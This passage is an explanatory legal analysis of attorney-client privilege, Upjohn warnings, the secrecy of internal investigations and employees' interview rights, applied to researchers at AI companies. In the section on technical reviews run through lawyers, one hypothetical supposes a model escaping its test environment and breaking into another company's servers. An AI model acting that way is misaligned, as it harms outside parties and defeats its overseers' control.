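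The lawyer then says that the conversation is privileged but that the privilege belongs solely to the company. This means the company can later choose to disclose the conversation to outsiders. A nervous employee could easily mistake "privileged" for a promise of protection.

The part about waiver can harm the employee most. Under the model wording, the company alone may decide to disclose the conversation to others, including state and federal agencies, without notifying the employee. If a researcher admits to breaking a rule, prosecutors may therefore obtain that admission as evidence without ever interviewing the researcher. The working group adds that lawyers may wish to mention that the authorities could treat a false statement to company counsel as a crime.

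Finally, the lawyer asks the employee to keep the interview confidential from everyone except their own lawyer. Colleagues then can't compare the questions they faced, which makes it harder for them to notice that an inquiry into a leak has become an inquiry into their politics or loyalties. The model wording allows the employee to discuss the underlying facts. If the lawyer leaves that out, a researcher may wrongly conclude that they can't discuss the subject at all. An instruction that impedes reports to regulators can also be unlawful.

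Lawyers justify the request for secrecy by saying that the company could lose its attorney-client privilege if the employee talks. That is doubtful when the employee has no authority to speak for the company. In *United States v. Chen* (1996), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that an employee cannot waive a company's privilege. A researcher who repeats the questions to a colleague faces a more realistic risk of being disciplined.

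After giving the warning, the lawyer asks whether the employee has questions and is willing to proceed. According to the working group, few employees refuse, because losing their job for failing to cooperate seems the more immediate danger.

### The lawyer's professional duties

Lawyers also have duties under their professional conduct rules, which state bars and courts enforce. The most relevant are two of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adapt and adopt. Rule 1.13(f) requires a company's lawyer to explain who the client is when the lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, that the company's interests are adverse to the employee's. Under Rule 4.3, a company's lawyer dealing with anyone who has no lawyer must not pretend to be neutral and must make reasonable efforts to correct a misunderstanding about the lawyer's role. If the person's interests may conflict with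 the company's, the only legal advice the lawyer can give them is to get a lawyer. California adopted its own versions of both rules in 2018.

Neither rule requires specific wording. Under Rule 1.13(f), the duty to explain also depends on whether the lawyer should recognize a conflict. In a leak investigation, anyone with access could be the source, so a lawyer would struggle to argue that no conflict was foreseeable. A lawyer helping engineers reconstruct a technical incident could argue this more easily, at least until someone asked who had ignored an alert.

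The position is less clear when a researcher approaches the lawyer, for example by asking in-house counsel, "Could I get into trouble for reporting this?" The ABA WCCC Working Group recommends giving the warning whenever a conflict is likely. If the researcher reasonably believed they were seeking personal legal advice, the lawyer might have to keep the conversation confidential even from the company, as they would for a prospective client. But courts often expect employees to understand that telling a company's lawyer something means telling the company. A researcher with a personal legal question would be much safer asking an outside lawyer.

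### Management controls the privilege

A company can act only through people, so someone has to exercise its privilege for it. The leading authority on who can do so is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985). Regulators suspected fraud at a small Chicago commodities broker, and its former lawyer, Gary Weintraub, refused to answer 23 of their questions, citing the firm's privilege. By then the firm was bankrupt and under the control of a trustee, who waived the privilege. The Court held that he could do so over the objections of the firm's former management.

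The Court started from the rule for solvent companies, which both sides accepted. Management has the power to claim or waive the privilege. Officers and directors normally exercise that power, and they must use it in the company's interests, not their own. New managers acquire the power when they take over, and former managers can't stop them from disclosing even what the former managers told the lawyers.

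An employee who speaks frankly because they trust the current leadership is therefore also taking a risk on future leaders. If lawyers for OpenAI had interviewed researchers during Sam Altman's brief absence in November 2023, the returning leadership would ordinarily have gained control of the interviews. Similarly, a company that acquires an AI lab could inherit the right to disclose conversations from years earlier.

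Management's duty to act in the company's interests does little to protect an interviewed researcher. If disclosing the interview might persuade prosecutors to charge the researcher instead of the company, executives could reasonably conclude that disclosure was in the company's interests.

### Claiming a personal privilege

An employee can try to show that the company's lawyer was also acting for them. The usual test comes from a case in which the heads of two failing securities firms had consulted a law firm about both the firms' problems and their own. Trustees later took over the firms, waived the corporate privilege and asked what the heads had discussed with the lawyers. Judge Seitz (1986), in *In the Matter of Bevill, Bresler & Schulman Asset Management Corporation*, set out five things that people in this position must prove:

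1. They approached the lawyer for legal advice.
2. They made clear that they wanted advice for themselves and not as representatives of the company.
3. The lawyer chose to speak to them as individuals, knowing that a conflict could arise.
4. The conversations were confidential.
5. The substance of the conversations did not concern the company's business or general affairs.

A researcher whom a lawyer summons to an interview will probably fail the first condition for personal privilege, because the lawyer approached them. The last condition, that the conversation not concern company matters, is also hard to meet. A question such as "Could the police charge me over what I told METR?" is personal, but answering it means discussing the company's dealings with METR. Some courts allow a personal privilege over the parts of a conversation that are separable from company matters, so a narrow claim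 may still be possible.

The Ninth Circuit adopted the *Bevill* test in *United States v. Graf* (2010), according to Mondaq's *Attorney-Client Privilege and Corporate Employees*. James Graf had founded a fraudulent health-coverage company but called himself a consultant. The court treated him as the functional equivalent of an employee and found that he had no personal privilege. His belief that the lawyers represented him was not enough to establish one, as SEC Actions' *Determining When There Is a Joint Attorney Client Relation* explains. An AI company might apply the same reasoning to a contractor who works alongside its safety staff, so the contractor may have no stronger claim to personal privilege than an employee.

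Before her fraud trial, Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, similarly asked the court to focus on whether she reasonably believed the company's law firm represented her, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Maintaining Privilege for Corporate Executives' Communications With Company Counsel* (2021). The court used the stricter *Graf* test and admitted the documents. If a founder who worked with the firm could not establish a personal privilege, a researcher who met its lawyers once would have little chance of doing so. ABI, a bankruptcy-law organization, advises executives to get an engagement letter that names them as individual clients.

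### When the warning is weak or missing

An employee might expect a bad warning to give them control over their answers. In the best-known federal cases, it did not.

In 2001, the internet company AOL investigated its dealings with PurchasePro. AOL's lawyers told three employees that they represented the company, which could waive the attorney-client privilege, but that they could also represent the employees as long as no conflict appeared. When one employee asked whether he needed his own lawyer, a lawyer from the outside firm said he did not recommend it. In 2004, a grand jury demanded the interview records. AOL agreed to hand them over, and the employees tried to stop it.

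In *In re Grand Jury Subpoena* (2005), often known as "Under Seal", the Fourth Circuit ruled against the AOL employees. They had neither asked for nor received personal legal advice, and they knew that AOL could disclose what they said. The court also distinguished "we can represent you" from "we do represent you". Few people without legal training would notice that distinction in an interview, though the rest of the warning made it fairly clear that AOL controlled disclosure.

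The court still criticized the "watered-down" warnings, which it called "a potential legal and ethical mine field". If the lawyers had represented both AOL and the employees, they would have had to withdraw and keep everyone's confidences once a conflict arose. One of the employees, Kent Wakeford, also relied on a later agreement between his lawyer and AOL's to share information confidentially, but it did not protect his earlier interviews because no such agreement existed when he gave them.

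The facts of *United States v. Ruehle* were better for the employee. William Ruehle was chief financial officer of Broadcom, a California chipmaker suspected of backdating stock options. In June 2006, lawyers from the company's outside law firm interviewed him. They later testified that they had given him the warning, but they had no notes of it, and he did not remember it. The trial judge believed Ruehle and found that he had reasonably thought the firm was representing him in related lawsuits. The judge barred the prosecution from using Ruehle's statements and referred the firm to the California State Bar.

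In *United States v. Ruehle* (2009), Judge Tallman reversed that decision for the Ninth Circuit. The appeals court accepted that Ruehle had received no warning and that the firm had been his lawyer too. But it held that his statements were not confidential, because he knew the company planned to pass the facts to its auditors. It made no difference that he never expected his statements to reach prosecutors. The court also held that the firm's possible breach of ethics rules was not in itself a reason to exclude the evidence.

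This reasoning depends partly on Ruehle's role in the review. He had helped to plan it, introduced the lawyers to the auditors and sat in on meetings where they discussed the findings. A junior researcher who did not know of plans to share the results would have a stronger claim that the conversation was confidential. In an inquiry like the one into the Hugging Face incident, that claim would be weaker if the researcher knew that outside evaluators would receive everything the staff said.

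The choice of court can also matter. The trial judge had relied on California law, which presumes that conversations between lawyer and client are confidential. Tallman held that federal law applied, and that it requires the person claiming the privilege to prove it. A California researcher might therefore have a better chance of protecting a personal conversation in a state employment lawsuit than in a federal prosecution.

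The ABA WCCC Working Group describes two more cases that employees lost, one involving a partner at the accounting firm KPMG and the other a campaign manager for the Teamsters union. In both, the courts criticized the lack of a clear warning but found no personal privilege. McGuireWoods' *Court Affirms the Comforting Bevill Backstop* says company lawyers who forgot the warning, or can't prove they gave it, can usually rely on *Bevill*. So a missing warning may get the lawyer into trouble with the bar without giving the employee any control over the interview.

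### When the questioner is a security officer

Public accounts don't establish whether lawyers directed the OpenAI security team's meetings with Korbak, Wang and Balesni, or whether anyone gave a warning.

A security officer is not subject to a lawyer's professional conduct rules and has no general duty to give an *Upjohn* warning, but may still be working for a lawyer. The test Wilson used covers conversations with a lawyer's subordinate if their purpose is legal assistance. If company counsel asked security staff to question a researcher so that counsel could advise on a possible lawsuit, the privilege might apply. Lawyers must also supervise the nonlawyers who assist them, so they can't avoid their own duties by sending someone else.

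If the security team was acting on its own to find a leaker, the conversation probably isn't privileged. That could help the researcher in a lawsuit, because their lawyer could demand the officer's notes, which might show that the officer asked about safety complaints. But prosecutors could demand the same notes, and the company could use the answers to justify a dismissal. Without a warning, the researcher might also mistake the meeting for a routine security check.

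A researcher can reduce the confusion by asking who is running the inquiry, whether a lawyer directed it, and whether the company considers the conversation privileged. The answers don't bind a court, but a written record of them could be useful later.

### An example: the skipped test

Suppose an AI company requires a test of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A researcher tells the company's lawyer in an interview that her team skipped the test because the launch date was close. She has received the full warning, and the interview meets the conditions in *Upjohn*.

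The lawyer can report this to management, even if the manager who ordered the team to skip the test will hear about it. The lawyer generally can't tell a regulator without the company's consent. One exception in the Model Rules allows but doesn't require a lawyer to reveal information to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", though a skipped test would rarely make harm that certain.

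Management can keep the conversation private or give it to prosecutors, even after keeping it private for a year. If the researcher said "I skipped it" without mentioning the manager's order, prosecutors might receive that incomplete account. The lawyer's summary may be the only record. Thomas's notes at Upjohn included his own views on which answers mattered, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave such notes especially strong protection because they can reveal how a lawyer is thinking. The researcher might therefore struggle to obtain the lawyer's notes to correct them.

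When a researcher tells the company's lawyer that her team skipped a test, the fact that the team skipped it does not become privileged. Investigators can't make her reveal what she told the lawyer, but she can't refuse to disclose a relevant fact merely because she also told it to the lawyer. The Supreme Court gave this answer in *Upjohn* to the worry that privilege would create a "zone of silence". The company in that case had given the tax authorities a list of the employees its lawyers had questioned, and the authorities interviewed about 25 of them directly.

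| Person | What she told the lawyer | That the team skipped the test |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Can repeat it to her own lawyer; otherwise needs the company's permission | Can report it where the law or company policy allows; may have to testify about it |
| Company's lawyer | Can tell management; generally needs the company's consent to tell outsiders | Generally needs the company's consent to tell outsiders |
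| Management | Can withhold it or waive the privilege | Can't use the privilege to withhold it |
| Regulator with power to demand evidence | Generally can't obtain it unless the company waives the privilege | Can question witnesses and demand the test records |

A company can't make its ordinary test logs privileged by sending copies to a lawyer. But a fact that isn't privileged may still be a trade secret. A researcher could have a legal right to tell a regulator that her team skipped a test, but no right to post the test questions online. Her position would also be weaker if she had learned about the skipped test only from the company lawyer's questions, because repeating it could reveal a privileged conversation.

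The privilege could hurt her most if the company later fired her. To prove retaliation, she might need to show that she had told the company about the test before it decided to fire her, and the clearest evidence would be in the lawyer's notes. A dated report to her manager or through the company's safety channel, separate from the interview and not written to get legal advice, would normally fall outside the privilege. Her own lawyer could ask for it in a lawsuit, even if the company withheld everything from the interview.

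## Can the company keep the findings secret?

A company can often keep the findings secret if lawyers ran the investigation and the company needed legal advice. Courts usually treat a lawyer's memo to the board as privileged, but not the server logs attached to it. Most disputes concern the documents in between, such as interview notes, an engineer's timeline or a consultant's report. A company tends to want these partly to find out whether it broke the law, and partly to fix the fault and decide whether to fire anyone.

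### How important must the legal purpose be?

Federal appeals courts give different answers. The answer most favorable to companies came from a lawsuit by Harry Barko, a former employee of the military contractor Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), who alleged fraud in KBR's wartime contracts in Iraq. Barko asked for the records of KBR's internal investigation. The trial judge ordered KBR to hand them over, reasoning that the company would have investigated anyway to comply with contracting rules and its own policies.

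In 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that order in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root*. It held that the privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. WilmerHale welcomed this standard as a major victory for company lawyers in *DC Circuit issues major ruling affirming broad applicability of attorney client privilege*. The privilege can apply even if a statute or regulation required the compliance program behind the investigation, according to Mondaq's *DC Circuit upholds protection of attorney client privilege in internal investigations*.

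The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, chose a stricter test in 2021. A company and its law firm had withheld documents from a grand jury, including some that mixed legal advice with tax preparation. The court held that these mixed documents are privileged only if legal advice was their primary purpose. The amended opinion, *In re Grand Jury* (2022), left open whether legal advice could be one of two primary purposes. It also described *Kellogg* as a ruling about the "very specific context" of corporate investigations, so a California judge might still follow *Kellogg* in a case about such an investigation.

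The U.S. Supreme Court took the case and heard argument in January 2023, as Federal Tax Crimes' *Ninth Circuit Adopts Primary Purpose Test for Attorney-Client Privilege* (2021) notes in an update, but then dismissed it without settling the question.

The latest major ruling concerns FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company involved in a bribery scandal. The company began two internal investigations after federal prosecutors brought charges (Heller, Ongun and colleagues, *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations*, 2025). Shareholders sued and asked for the files. The trial judge ordered FirstEnergy to produce them, reasoning that the company had wanted business advice and later used the results for business decisions (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Sixth Circuit Decision on Privilege and Work-Product Protections*, 2025).

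On October 3, 2025, the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three nearby states, vacated the order. McGuireWoods' *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege and Work Product Principles for High-Stakes Internal Investigations* (2025) summarizes the ruling as holding that later business use does not defeat the privilege. The court also rejected a separation between gathering facts and giving legal advice, writing, "There is no such thing as legal advice without facts" (quoted in Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit reaffirms privilege protections during internal investigations*).

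If a fired researcher sues under California law, the state's privilege rules apply even in federal court, and they can favor the employer. In *City of Petaluma v. Superior Court* (2016), a California appeals court held that an outside lawyer's investigation was privileged even though the city had hired her to find facts, not to recommend what to do.

### A technical review run through lawyers

Suppose a model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's servers. The AI company's general counsel tells the engineers to reconstruct what happened and report to her.

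Under *Kellogg*, much of the engineers' report to her would probably be privileged. A lawsuit is an obvious risk after a break-in, so getting legal advice would be a significant purpose of the report even if the engineers had to do the same work to repair the system. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, an opponent could argue that the main purpose was repair. A judge would probably review each document and might protect an analysis of the company's liability but not a list of software fixes.

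Under *FirstEnergy*, the company could use the findings to retrain the model or dismiss someone without losing the privilege. The decision would help less with showing that the review had a legal purpose, because FirstEnergy was responding to a federal criminal case, which is a much clearer reason to want a lawyer than a strange result in a safety test.

The closest precedents are about data breaches. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a hack, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. The bank already had a contract with the firm for this kind of work and would have needed a similar report anyway. It had also given the report to about 50 employees and four regulators. In 2015 a court let the retailer Target keep most of the material from its lawyers' inquiry confidential because Target had run a separate inquiry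 for ordinary business purposes.

An AI company could copy Target by keeping an ordinary technical report separate from its lawyers' inquiry. Engineers and outside evaluators could read the technical report and learn from it, which would be good for safety. But the company might move every awkward question, such as who ignored an alert, into the lawyers' inquiry.

### Work product and waiver

Investigators' documents may also be protected as work product. The original opinion in the tax case, the Ninth Circuit's *In re Grand Jury* (2021), describes the usual test. A court asks whether someone created the document because of expected litigation, and whether it would have existed in much the same form otherwise. Capital One's claim to work-product protection failed under this test.

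An opponent can obtain factual material covered by work product protection by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. If a company had deleted a researcher's experiment logs, for example, she might obtain an investigator's summary of them. Opponents can rarely obtain the lawyers' own opinions this way.

A company generally waives attorney-client privilege by voluntarily giving a privileged document to an outsider. In the Ninth Circuit, a company that gives such a document to prosecutors can't then withhold it from people who sue. Work product protection is harder to lose, because usually only disclosure to an adversary, or disclosure that makes it much easier for an adversary to get the material, waives it. If a company shared its lawyers' incident memo with an evaluator such as METR, it would therefore risk the attorney-client privilege but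 might keep the work product protection. That risk gives company lawyers a reason to limit what evaluators see, even when the company has nothing to hide.

Merely mentioning an investigation is much less likely to waive privilege. Barko tried again to get KBR's files, partly on the ground that KBR had referred to its investigation in court papers. The D.C. Circuit sided with KBR a second time in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* (2015). Cadwalader's *DC Circuit upholds attorney client privilege again* (2015) says the decision leaves much less room to argue that any mention is a waiver. OpenAI could therefore probably announce that "a thorough investigation" had found violations by the three researchers, and refuse to give details, without waiving privilege.

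A company that uses the investigation to defend itself in court risks having to disclose the findings. In *WellPoint Health Networks v. Superior Court* (1997), a California appeals court explained that an employer can't rely on the adequacy of an investigation and also use privilege to stop the other side from examining it. This is probably a dismissed researcher's best way to get privileged findings. A careful employer would try to avoid disclosure by defending the dismissal with the underlying messages and access logs instead.

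### Meta's lawyers and child-safety research

The crime-fraud exception removes the privilege from communications that a client uses to commit or further a crime or fraud. A recent dispute over the exception concerned researchers who, like AI safety researchers, were employed to find harm in their employer's products.

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers alleged that the company had suppressed research on harm to children. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024 and studied the safety of its virtual reality headsets. In the *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he told a Senate subcommittee that researchers studying sensitive topics had to submit plans, data and reports to an assigned lawyer at every stage. He said Meta removed questions about emotional harm from his studies and demanded that he erase evidence that children in Germany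 had faced demands for sex acts.

In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he wrote that company lawyers edited the results in nearly every report he published after Frances Haugen, an earlier Meta whistleblower, came forward in 2021. They told researchers who objected that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes". Savage (2025), another former researcher, wrote that the legal team never let her do research with children under 13. Lawyers also advised staff to put "sensitive" studies under attorney-client privilege, according to Washington Post reporting summarized in Shafaq News' *Meta accused of curbing child-safety research in VR*.

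Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies since the start of 2022 on issues including youth safety and well-being, according to Fox News' *Hawley pushes legal action Meta whistleblowers detail child abuse VR*. It also denied that lawyers edited results, and said privacy law required it to delete data collected without a parent's consent from children under 13. Sattizahn replied that the deleted material came from an interview with a mother who had consented, and that it did not identify the child.

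The figure of 180 studies is good evidence against a total ban on such research, but the researchers had not alleged one. The figure also doesn't show what lawyers changed in those studies. Comparing drafts from before and after legal review would be a better test, and courts have since ordered Meta to produce some drafts in a related dispute.

That dispute began when the District of Columbia sued Meta over harm to teenagers. Meta handed over four documents and then demanded them back as privileged. In them, researchers discussed advice they had received from Meta's lawyers between November 2022 and July 2023. The documents concern teenagers on Meta's social media platforms, so they do not directly confirm the allegations about virtual reality.

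Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents and ruled for the District on October 23, 2025, in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability when it already faced related lawsuits. In two of the documents, researchers relayed advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research because of lawsuits. Williams rejected a separate argument that Meta had waived the privilege when an executive publicly denied burying research, because he had revealed no legal advice.

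Probable cause is a low standard. Williams wrote in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct. Meta said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider and accused Meta of "sleight of hand", as Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*. Within ten days, two California courts had looked at the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court considered sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that versions from before and after the lawyers'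 advice still existed. The state court held that advice on how to direct, describe or publish research stays privileged as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

The federal court did require Meta to produce complete versions of the documents, according to *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case* (Yuan, 2026). In May 2026 the court again rejected the crime-fraud argument but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a slide deck, according to *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (Daily Journal, 2026). On July 16 the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn Williams's ruling. *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (MLex, 2026) reports that the appeals court would have stepped in only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion. Her ruling therefore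 stands, but the appeals court did not endorse it.

The California approach seems more workable. Lawyers often give good advice about careless wording, and little of that advice would be privileged if all advice that makes a lawsuit harder to win counted as misconduct. But under the California approach, an AI company's lawyer could privately tell a researcher to drop a dangerous result from a report. The company's opponents could probably get both drafts but not the lawyer's message. The original draft would then be the researcher's main evidence, and saving the new version over it could destroy that evidence.

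The crime-fraud exception will rarely force a company to disclose an internal investigation, because companies usually investigate after the suspected misconduct has ended. In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to apply the exception to a document that Meta had created after the alleged crime was complete. The exception could apply to an investigation that was itself part of an ongoing cover-up.

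### The review of Sam Altman's removal

OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, and reinstated him within days. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to review these events and oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2023).

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings. The firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or security, had led to Altman's removal. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." WilmerHale noted that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Korbak and colleagues later made a similar complaint about the rumored board memo in their own case.

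OpenAI has not published anything fuller, and a fuller report may not exist. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in 2026 that WilmerHale gave its findings orally and wrote no report. Farrow also discussed the review in Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, wrote that OpenAI had not made "the report" public, but a journalist could use that phrase without knowing whether a written report existed.

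Lawyers sometimes prefer oral reports because they leave no document for an opponent to demand. Oral reports also make it harder for anyone to check the findings later. An employee who told WilmerHale about a safety concern can't find out whether the board heard about it, or why the firm concluded that safety wasn't the cause.

Elon Musk's lawyers in his lawsuit against OpenAI asked the judge to keep WilmerHale's findings from the jury, arguing that OpenAI planned to present a one-sided summary, according to PYMNTS.

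### Interviews in England

English law recognizes two relevant privileges. Legal advice privilege resembles the American attorney-client privilege. Litigation privilege also covers communications with third parties, including witnesses, but only if adversarial proceedings have begun or are reasonably in prospect and the dominant purpose of the communication is to conduct them.

An employee isn't necessarily the client. The Bank of England set up a unit of three officials to deal with its lawyers during an official inquiry into a bank collapse. In *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that only this unit was the client, so legal advice privilege did not cover what other staff had prepared for the lawyers. The result is close to the control group test that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Upjohn*.

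In the *RBS Rights Issue Litigation* (2016), shareholders suing the Royal Bank of Scotland wanted notes of interviews with 124 current and former employees. The bank argued that American law should apply, under which the notes would have been privileged. The High Court applied English law and ruled that the notes were not privileged, because the bank had authorized the employees to provide information but not to seek legal advice on its behalf.

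A company has a better chance if it can claim litigation privilege. In *SFO v ENRC* (2018), the Serious Fraud Office wanted records of the mining company ENRC's internal investigation into alleged corruption. The Court of Appeal found that ENRC had reasonably expected a prosecution when its lawyers interviewed staff, so it protected the interview notes. The judges said they would have departed from *Three Rivers* if they could, but only the UK Supreme Court can overrule it.

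An AI company with offices in San Francisco and London might interview two researchers about the same incident before anyone expects a lawsuit or prosecution. An English court might then order the company to disclose the notes from both interviews, while an American court might protect them.

### What can the researcher obtain?

An American employee generally has no right to a copy of the interview notes or the investigation report, even if the company dismissed them because of it. California generally doesn't require private employers to give reasons for a dismissal, but Minnesota does if the employee asks in writing within 15 working days. In Britain, employees with enough service can request written reasons, which the employer must provide within 14 days.

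Several other laws can give a researcher part of the file without a lawsuit.

| Request | What the researcher can get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| California personnel file | Records about their performance or any grievance concerning them, within 30 days | Excludes records of an investigation into a possible crime; the right pauses if they sue over a personnel matter |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Personal information a large company holds about them, normally within 45 days | Excludes privileged material and trade secrets |
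| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | A summary of some outside investigators' findings, after the employer has punished them | The employer need not name sources; in-house inquiries don't count |
| UK or EU data-access request | A copy of their personal data, normally within one month | The company can protect other people's data and, in the UK, withhold privileged material |

The exclusion for possible crimes could matter a lot in a leak investigation. Stealing trade secrets can be a crime, so a company could argue that its whole leak file falls outside the personnel-file law. A researcher who plans to sue should request the file first, because the right to see it pauses during the lawsuit.

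The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates credit reports, but it also covers some firms that investigate people for a fee. If an employer punishes someone for suspected misconduct based on such a firm's report, it must then give that person a summary of the report's "nature and substance". Lawyers disagree on whether this applies to investigations by law firms. Public accounts suggest that OpenAI's own security team handled the whole investigation of the three researchers it dismissed. If so, the summary requirement wouldn't help them, but they could still ask whether an outside firm had contributed.

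European requests probably give a researcher the most access to the investigator's own opinions. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, an investigator's note that a researcher "seemed evasive" would be the researcher's personal data. The researcher is entitled to a copy of the data, so the company may be able to supply extracts instead of the whole document. In Britain, if a lawyer's interview notes fall outside both kinds of privilege, the company can't cite privilege to leave them out of its reply.

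## Can a researcher refuse to answer, bring someone along or record the interview?

A researcher at a private company can refuse to answer questions, but the company can usually fire them for it. The stated reason can matter even for an at-will employee, because many stock and severance plans give nothing further to people dismissed "for cause".

### Refusing to answer

The leading case is *Gilman v. Marsh & McLennan Cos* (2016), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In 2004 New York's attorney general was investigating Marsh, an insurance broker, over rigged bids. An employee of another company pleaded guilty and named two Marsh employees, William Gilman and Edward McNenney, as co-conspirators. Marsh suspended them with pay and told them to sit for interviews or lose their jobs. Each refused through his lawyer, and Marsh fired him the next day. Gilman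 had tried to retire the day before he was fired, but the court held that he could not avoid a dismissal for cause that way.

The two men sued for their unvested stock and severance pay and lost. Under Delaware law, which governed their contracts, refusing a reasonable order is cause for dismissal. The court accepted that Marsh had put them in "the tough position of choosing between employment and incrimination", but it found the order reasonable because the allegations concerned their work and endangered the company.

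A researcher in a leak investigation might have a slightly better argument. A witness had accused Gilman and McNenney under oath, whereas a researcher may be suspected only because they had access to a document. But the court wrote that "no doctrine limits a company's inquiries as to allegations of employee misconduct", so a judge would probably find ordinary questions about a leak reasonable too. Questions about a researcher's general loyalty to the company would be harder to defend.

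An employer may also treat a poor memory as a failure to cooperate. According to thezvi, OpenAI called Aschenbrenner "unforthcoming during the investigation" because he couldn't remember whom he had sent a document to. A researcher can ask to see the relevant documents first or for a few days to prepare, which is much safer than refusing. Marsh spent weeks trying to arrange Gilman's interview and fired him only after he refused to attend.

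### When the government is behind the interview

Government employees have more protection because of *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), in which police officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets had to answer questions or lose their jobs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use answers obtained under that threat in a criminal trial. A government AI evaluator might still have to answer questions to keep their job, but prosecutors could not use those answers against them at trial.

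An employee of a private company gets this protection only if the government was effectively responsible for the interview. Gilman and McNenney argued that it was, because Marsh was cooperating with the attorney general. The Second Circuit disagreed because Marsh's share price was falling, its clients and directors wanted answers, and the company had asked for the interviews before its new chief executive met the attorney general to discuss the case.

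The employee had a much stronger argument in *United States v. Connolly*, decided in the Southern District of New York in 2019. In 2010 a federal regulator asked Deutsche Bank to "voluntarily" investigate whether its staff had manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Gavin Black, a trader, had no lawyer with him at his first three interviews with the bank's outside lawyers. The partner who led the investigation testified that employees had to "cooperate or find new employment, basically".

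The judge looked for a close connection between the government and the bank, which could come from coercion, control or joint work. The government also had to have influenced the particular interviews Black challenged. She found strong evidence of both. Officials had told the bank whom to interview and when, and had received detailed summaries. They did not interview anyone at the bank themselves until late 2013, about three and a half years after the investigation began.

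Black still lost the motion. Massey, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *U.S. v. Connolly*, explain that prosecutors had not used his statements at trial, and that the statements had not otherwise tainted the investigation. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2022 for unrelated reasons. The judge's finding about the government's role did not change the outcome, so it is a fairly weak precedent.

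If an AI company has its own reasons for questioning staff to find a journalist's source, the situation looks more like *Marsh*. If the FBI told the company which researchers to question and what to ask them, it would be closer to *Connolly*. A researcher's lawyer should therefore ask whether any government agency requested the interview.

### Bringing a colleague or union representative

American employees with a union can ask for a union representative at any interview they reasonably believe could lead to discipline. The Supreme Court upheld this right in *NLRB v. J. Weingarten* (1975). The employee must ask for the representative. The employer can then agree, cancel the interview, or let the employee choose between continuing alone and having no interview. If there is no interview, the employer can decide the case without hearing the employee's side.

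The right comes from a federal law that protects employees who act together, including most employees without a union. The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces this law, extended the *Weingarten* right to non-union employees in 2000, then reversed itself in *IBM Corp.* (2004). The board's majority worried, among other things, that a colleague in the room might not keep the investigation confidential. Non-union employees can still ask to bring a colleague, and the company can refuse but can't punish them merely for asking. Few researchers at American AI companies have a recognized union, so most depend on company policy.

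The board does not appear to have changed this rule in 2025 or 2026. For 10 months it had too few members to decide cases, according to IBEW's *New NLRB Attacking Historic Gains for Workers Under Biden-Era Board* (2026), a union publication. Since August 2026 it has had a 3–1 Republican majority. Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* explains that, by custom, the board needs three votes to overturn a precedent. Commentators expect the new majority to overturn rulings that favor employees, so *IBM Corp.*, which favors employers, will probably survive.

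In Britain, every worker can bring a colleague or a trade union official to a disciplinary hearing, whether or not the employer recognizes the union. The companion can present the worker's case and confer with them, but can't answer questions for them. If the companion is unavailable, the worker can propose a new time up to five working days later.

The right to bring someone generally doesn't cover a fact-finding meeting, where a researcher is most likely to say something damaging. It would help more at a meeting like the one Korbak had with OpenAI's head of safety. A British employer who called a meeting to decide on dismissal would normally have to let the employee bring someone.

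### Hiring a lawyer, and paying for one

A researcher may consult a lawyer before an interview, but a private employer generally doesn't have to let the lawyer attend. McNenney alleged that his employer, Marsh, had told him to come to his interview without a lawyer, which Marsh denied. The Second Circuit said such an instruction would have made no difference. Marsh already had cause to fire him, so it could presumably set conditions on letting him explain himself.

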